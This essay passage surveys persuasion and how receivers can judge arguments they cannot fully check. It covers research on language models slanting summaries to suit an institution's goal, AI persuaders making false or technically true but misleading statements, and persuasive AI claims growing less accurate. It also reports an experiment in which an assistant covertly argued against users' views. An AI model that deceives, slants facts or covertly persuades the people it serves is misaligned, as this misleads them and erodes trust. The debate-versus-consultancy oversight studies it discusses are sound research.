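Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a listener, found by Sam Eisenstat, that is harder to manipulate. It treats the statements it hears as random draws, each consistent with those before, and updates on the order in which they arrive. Any undecided sentence could be drawn next, so its probability can't fall below the chance of drawing it. The listener's beliefs also settle on the same final values whatever order the sender chooses. But if a sentence has a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn, the guarantee doesn't stop the sender from pushing its probability down that far. For a receiver who only wants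 to know what is proved, the simplest defence is to leave x marked as open until somebody proves or refutes it.

Proofs help less with facts about the world. Genuine service records don't show whether any are missing, so the car buyer also needs something like a signed list from the garage of every visit the car made. Similarly, medical researchers can register their trials before they know the results, so that readers can look for trials whose results were never published. These lists reveal a missing record only if the visit or trial is listed, so the buyer still can't rule out that the owner took the car to another garage in 2023.

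A sender can slant a message without omitting anything. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested language models in 12 configurations on 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. For each scenario, the models wrote one neutral summary and another for an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The goal hardly changed which facts the summaries contained. Even in the worst case, the extra bias in coverage was equivalent to about one fact in every eleven summaries.

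The order and wording changed more. In the configuration with the largest shift, a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one about 17 percentage points more often than in the neutral summaries. All 12 also worded the facts to suit the goal, for example by describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900". These scores don't measure the summaries' effect on readers. A careful reader could undo some of this slant by listing the six facts, but that wouldn't recover any facts a summary had left out.

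Senders who are free to lie seldom rely on selection alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI persuaders tried to talk people into particular answers. AI persuaders made false statements in 51% of conversations and misleading but technically true ones in 37%. For humans the figures were 49% and 25%. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations (1.4%) contained misleading statements without false ones. These figures are weak evidence of how persuaders would behave if a receiver checked every statement, because they could then no longer succeed by lying but could still mislead by selection. A sender can do this without finding the most persuasive set of facts, which can be hard to compute. Judges agreed less on misleading statements than on any other category, so a receiver who has removed the false statements may find it hard to say what is wrong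 with the rest.

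## Judging persuasive arguments that cannot be fully checked

A sender who wants to persuade with true facts has to choose which ones to report. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, argues that this choice is computationally much harder than the receiver's task of updating on the report.

The model starts with a list of possible cases, each with a probability. The claim is true in some of them (the favourable cases) and false in the rest. Each fact rules out some cases. The receiver crosses off every case that the reported facts rule out, and then believes the claim to the degree that the remaining probability lies in favourable cases. If E stands for the favourable cases and R for the reported facts,

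P(E | R) = probability of the favourable cases left / probability of all the cases left.

The sender has to find out whether any selection of facts raises this figure to a given threshold, and 50 facts allow about 10¹⁵ selections. The receiver only crosses off cases and adds up what is left, which takes time roughly proportional to the size of the table.

Choosing which facts to report is sometimes easy. To suggest that Yudkowsky's coin favours heads, the sender reports every head and no tails, because each flip shifts the odds by the same factor whatever else the receiver has heard. The choice is harder when facts interact, so that one fact helps the sender when reported with a second but hurts when reported with a third. Wojtowicz proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem in NP.

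### An error in the proof, and a repair

The theorem is correct, but its published proof is not. The proof starts from exact cover, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the sets in a collection together contain every element exactly once. Wojtowicz builds a persuasion problem in which the sender succeeds if the chosen sets together contain every element and no element belongs to all of them. The proof wrongly treats the second condition as meaning that no two chosen sets overlap.

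The sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} show the difference. Together they contain 1, 2 and 3, and no number is in all three sets, so the sender succeeds by reporting all three facts. But any two sets overlap and no single set contains all three numbers, so there is no exact cover.

A deeper problem with the construction is that its threshold is certainty. Facts can only rule out cases, and none of them rules out the one favourable case, so an extra fact can't hurt. The sender can report everything and see whether that is enough. Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, identified the confusion about overlapping sets, proved that persuasion with a threshold of 1 is always easy, and gave a corrected proof from exact cover with a threshold below 1. Wojtowicz posted a revised version of the paper two months later, and its abstract states the same result.

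A shorter repair uses set cover, another NP-complete problem. Given n sets and a number k smaller than n, set cover asks whether k or fewer of the sets contain every element between them. To turn this into a persuasion problem, give the sender one fact for each set and make the following list of cases:

- For each set, one favourable case of weight 1, which only that set's fact rules out.
- For each element, one unfavourable case of weight n, which the fact for any set containing that element rules out.
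- One more unfavourable case of weight 1, which no fact rules out.

Dividing each weight by the total turns the weights into probabilities. Each reported fact removes one favourable case, so the sender wants to report few facts, but leaving an element uncovered lowers the odds more. If the sender reports j facts whose sets cover every element, the odds on the claim are n − j to 1. If any element is uncovered, the unfavourable cases weigh at least n + 1 and the favourable ones at most n, so the odds are worse than even. So the sender can reach odds of n − k to 1 exactly when some k or fewer of the sets cover every element. A fast method for choosing the best facts would therefore also solve set cover quickly.

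With the three sets above and k = 2, the sender needs even odds:

| Facts reported | Favourable weight left | Unfavourable weight left | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| Any one | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| Any two | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 0% |

All three facts in the model are true, so the real case is the one consistent with all of them, and in that case the claim is false. A sender who reports only two of the facts more than doubles the receiver's belief in the false claim without saying anything untrue.

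The two-fact report is still a kind of certificate, because the receiver can confirm that belief should be 50% given only those two facts. But an opponent can report all three facts, and that report also passes the receiver's check. By contrast, nobody can produce valid certificates both that 131 is prime and that it is composite. A shrewder receiver would also ask why the sender stopped at two facts, as the buyers do in unraveling, but Demski's theorem rules out a program that does this correctly for every possible speaker.

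### What the theorem explains

Wojtowicz uses the result to explain why so many clever people have worked in persuasion, which an often-cited 1995 estimate puts at a quarter of GDP. The result might also explain why lawyers and politicians can change people's minds using facts that are already public, since the audience could not easily have selected the same facts without help.

The theorem gives this explanation only limited support, because it concerns the hardest cases and the exact threshold. In the set-cover construction, a sender who uses a fast, approximate method does nearly as well as a perfect one. Suppose there are 1,000 sets and 1,000 elements, and the smallest cover uses 10 sets. Repeatedly taking the set with the most uncovered elements never uses more than 74 sets. The odds are then at least 926 to 1 instead of 990 to 1, and few receivers would notice the difference. By contrast,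 *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) shows that when a sender fixes in advance what evidence to present in every situation, even getting close to the best plan can be hard, unless P = NP. It proves a similar, weaker result for a receiver who has to fix in advance which evidence to act on, as the employer does in Glazer and Rubinstein's example.

In the easy half of the theorem, the receiver can update quickly because the model supplies a complete list of cases with their probabilities. Nobody has such a list for whether a higher minimum wage would reduce employment, so a person reading an argument about it has to go by how convincing the argument seems, and perhaps by how much effort the author put into it.

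### When effort stops being evidence

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, argue that AI makes an author's effort much less informative. A "mental proof" is their term for an observable act that certifies something unobservable about a person's mind, such as an intention or an ability. People use such acts when they can't rely on a reputation or contract. Their main example is an apology.

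An apology is a costly signal. Suppose forgiveness is worth 5 units of effort to anyone who has hurt a friend. Someone who cares about the friend has already thought about what happened, so a thoughtful apology takes them 2 units to write, while it takes someone who doesn't care 8. Only the person who cares will write one, so the friend can take it seriously. If an AI system lets both of them produce the same letter with 1 unit of effort, both will send it, and the friend can't use it to tell whether the sender cares.

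If AI only halves both amounts of effort, to 1 and 4, the indifferent person still gains by writing. The signal would work only if the benefit were less than 4. Wojtowicz and DeDeo state more generally that making thinking easier limits how large a benefit can depend on the signal.

A good apology also works as a proof of knowledge, a term Wojtowicz and DeDeo borrow from cryptography. It describes what happened, who suffered and which norm the writer broke, and a writer who hadn't understood the injury would struggle to get these details right. An AI model weakens this evidence too, because the writer can use it to get the details right without understanding them.

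In a 2023 experiment by Glikson and Asscher, people found apologies less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI to correct spelling and grammar did not have these effects.

A letter with forty references used to show that its author had spent weeks on the subject, but now the author may have spent a minute. This matters to an editor or official who used visible effort to decide which letters to read, though not to a receiver who can check the whole argument. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect the harm to fall mostly on people outside trusted networks and institutions, because they have to prove themselves through visible effort. An editor can recover some evidence of effort by questioning the author face to face, but this takes the editor's time.

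### How far a conversation can move people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report the largest experiment on AI persuasion so far in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 adults in the UK each talk with one of 19 language models, which had instructions to argue for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average.

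In the average condition, opinion moved 9.4 points towards the assigned position compared with a control group. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point. Of the eight strategies tested, telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing and a technique from political canvassing did worse than the plain instruction.

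Hackenburg and colleagues then used a model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. The model's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, opinion moved 15.9 points, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

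The false claims may be a side effect of making many claims quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make facts up, and it was no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. However, they also found no sign that false claims persuaded better than true ones after controlling for the total number of claims.

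In the most persuasive conditions, a conversation contained about 22 claims, of which six or seven were inaccurate. A receiver who checked three claims at random would find at least one inaccurate claim about two times in three. The receiver would then know that the sender was careless or dishonest, but not whether the sender's conclusion was wrong.

Evidence also seems to account for most of the effect when AI models argue people out of conspiracy theories. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared several versions of such conversations, and only the version in which the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument did clearly worse. A version with half as many words and about a third fewer claims worked roughly as well as the original. This is somewhat at odds with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.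 Perhaps a believer in one particular theory needs only a few relevant facts, and more of them add little.

### Persuasion outside the survey

In all of these experiments, the participants had agreed to sit through the argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with the usual features, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against the user's existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant, and one of them finished with a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

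| | Eight weeks of quiet persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The quiet version had few opportunities to persuade. The assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and the subject never came up for 40% of the users in that group, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Rarity doesn't fully explain the result, because the estimated effect was only 0.068 even among users who got the argument because of their group. A passing remark is probably just a weak argument. A typical mention was 54 words long, while the open conversation contained 212 words about basic income.

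Users also rated the quietly persuasive assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried this on a large scale would risk losing customers for very little influence, although Velez and colleagues point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

The open conversation is more troubling for the receiver because participants changed their minds even though they could tell the chatbot was trying to persuade them. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" than a control group rated a chatbot that talked about autumn. Warnings help somewhat, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. But the newer model in that study made about two checkable claims per message, nearly three times the rate in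 Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so even a forewarned reader would have had more to check.

The chatbot in the open conversation argued against each person's existing view. It moved supporters of basic income by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents by 0.22, in opposite directions. Support for basic income is partly a matter of values, so neither group was simply right or wrong, but the size of these shifts doesn't show which side had the better case.

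### One adviser or two

To test whether people can tell good arguments from bad ones, researchers need questions with known answers. Several groups have compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. In most of these experiments, the adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues asked judges hard reading-comprehension questions about a passage they hadn't read. The judges saw only the experts' arguments and short quotations from the passage. They chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate between two human experts and 74% after a consultation with one. More than half of the errors in consultations happened because the expert obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can stop this by quoting the evidence that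 the first expert wants to leave out. When the experts were more skilled, debate seemed to work better and consultation worse.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in place of experts. Human judges were 88% accurate with a debate, compared with 60% without help. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made judges more accurate. This encouraging result makes sense if true answers are easier to defend against an opponent who has read the same text.

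In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on more kinds of question, with language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout. It also helped judges do better than they did alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but otherwise the results of that comparison were mixed. A person who reads an argument about biochemistry is often in the second situation, where nothing is hidden but they don't know enough to use the information. Zhang and colleagues, who review all three studies, designed their own protocol for a single adviser because that is what most users of AI have.

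The comparison with consultancy also depends on how often the adviser is wrong. If an adviser were right 95% of the time and a judge's verdicts were right only 74% of the time, the judge would do better to accept every answer without hearing the argument. The judge's assessment is useful only when it is more reliable than the adviser or when the judge makes different mistakes.

Chenglei Si and colleagues found a similar problem in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024). They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge factual claims with help from either a language model's explanations or search results. People worked faster with the explanations and were about as accurate overall, but they tended to follow them even when the explanations were wrong. When the model explained both why a claim might be true and why it might be false, people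 followed wrong explanations less often, but they still did no better than with search results. Having one model write both sides is evidently not equivalent to a debate between two informed opponents who each try to win.

### Declining to be moved

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2013) recommends a more drastic response to arguments one can't assess. He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and finding him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the replies to them, for several more rounds.

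Alexander made up his mind after reading other unorthodox authors. One argued that Noah's Flood was a memory of the fall of Atlantis, and others traced it to a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilization or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but at most one could be right. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors. If somebody now gives him a brilliant argument about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but still refuse to change his mind.

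He defends this as correct by Bayes' rule:

odds after hearing the argument = odds before × P(convincing if true) / P(convincing if false).

Suppose a reader gives a strange theory a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. If arguments for false theories convince this reader as often as arguments for true ones, being convinced is no evidence for the theory, and the chance stays at 1 in 1,000. If arguments for true theories convince the reader 90% of the time and arguments for false ones 45%, being convinced raises the chance to only about 1 in 500.

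The denominator plays the same role as a checker's soundness error. The policy therefore gives no reason to ignore a surprising theorem with a Lean proof, because false theorems very rarely pass Lean's check. It applies where readers can judge an argument only by whether it convinces them, and where senders can produce convincing arguments for any claim they like. AI models now do this for anyone on almost any political issue, so the policy covers more of what people read than it did in 2013.

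Some of Alexander's readers thought he gave up too easily. One replied that it's easy enough to look up an encyclopedia article and a scholarly paper or two, see whether a study had 15 subjects or 15,000, and check the arithmetic. Another reader knew people with science PhDs who sounded just as confident and believed that global warming was a hoax. A third had followed the debate between evolutionists and creationists and found that it eventually becomes clear who is right. Alexander answered that this case is unusual because experts have rebutted creationist arguments point by point, which historians rarely do for authors like Velikovsky. The debate experiments support both Alexander and the third reader, since judges did well when an informed opponent was present and worse without one.

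The persuasion experiments suggest that arguments do sway ordinary people, at least on political issues where they have no settled view. On average, participants changed their ratings after spending nine minutes with a chatbot. This is evidence against another reader's objection that people already ignore arguments too much.

How much harm a policy of resisting clever arguments does depends on what a person already believes. Alexander falls back on the consensus of archaeologists, which is probably right. A believer in a conspiracy theory who followed the same rule would fall back on the conspiracy theory. In one version of the conversations in *Just the Facts*, belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points from an average of 82.5, and someone who followed the rule would have missed that improvement. The rule therefore needs some way of choosing whom to trust, and people who distrust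 the experts will apply it to the experts' arguments first.

It can also do harm when someone starts with sound beliefs. Alexander praises doctors who ignore exciting new studies until reviewers have assessed them, because so many turn out to be wrong. This spares their patients many useless treatments, but when a new treatment does work, some patients go without it for years.

Much of this loss comes from treating doubt about an argument as a reason not to investigate it. Suppose a stranger sends a homeowner a long chemical argument that a certain boiler leaks carbon monoxide. If one such warning in a hundred is right, the homeowner should stay doubtful but still buy a $30 detector, which works even if the homeowner doesn't understand the chemistry. One commenter similarly advised Alexander to test arguments against reality. He replied that in the fields that worry him, the evidence usually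 leaves too much room for interpretation. He is probably right about ancient history and nutrition, and a reader with no cheap test and no expertise loses little by keeping their current view.

A society in which everyone ignored persuasive arguments would never correct its experts. Alexander says he is glad that some people never learn to ignore them, because only those people can find out when a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong. They then have to get everyone else to listen, and an unknown author can no longer do that just by sending a long, careful letter.
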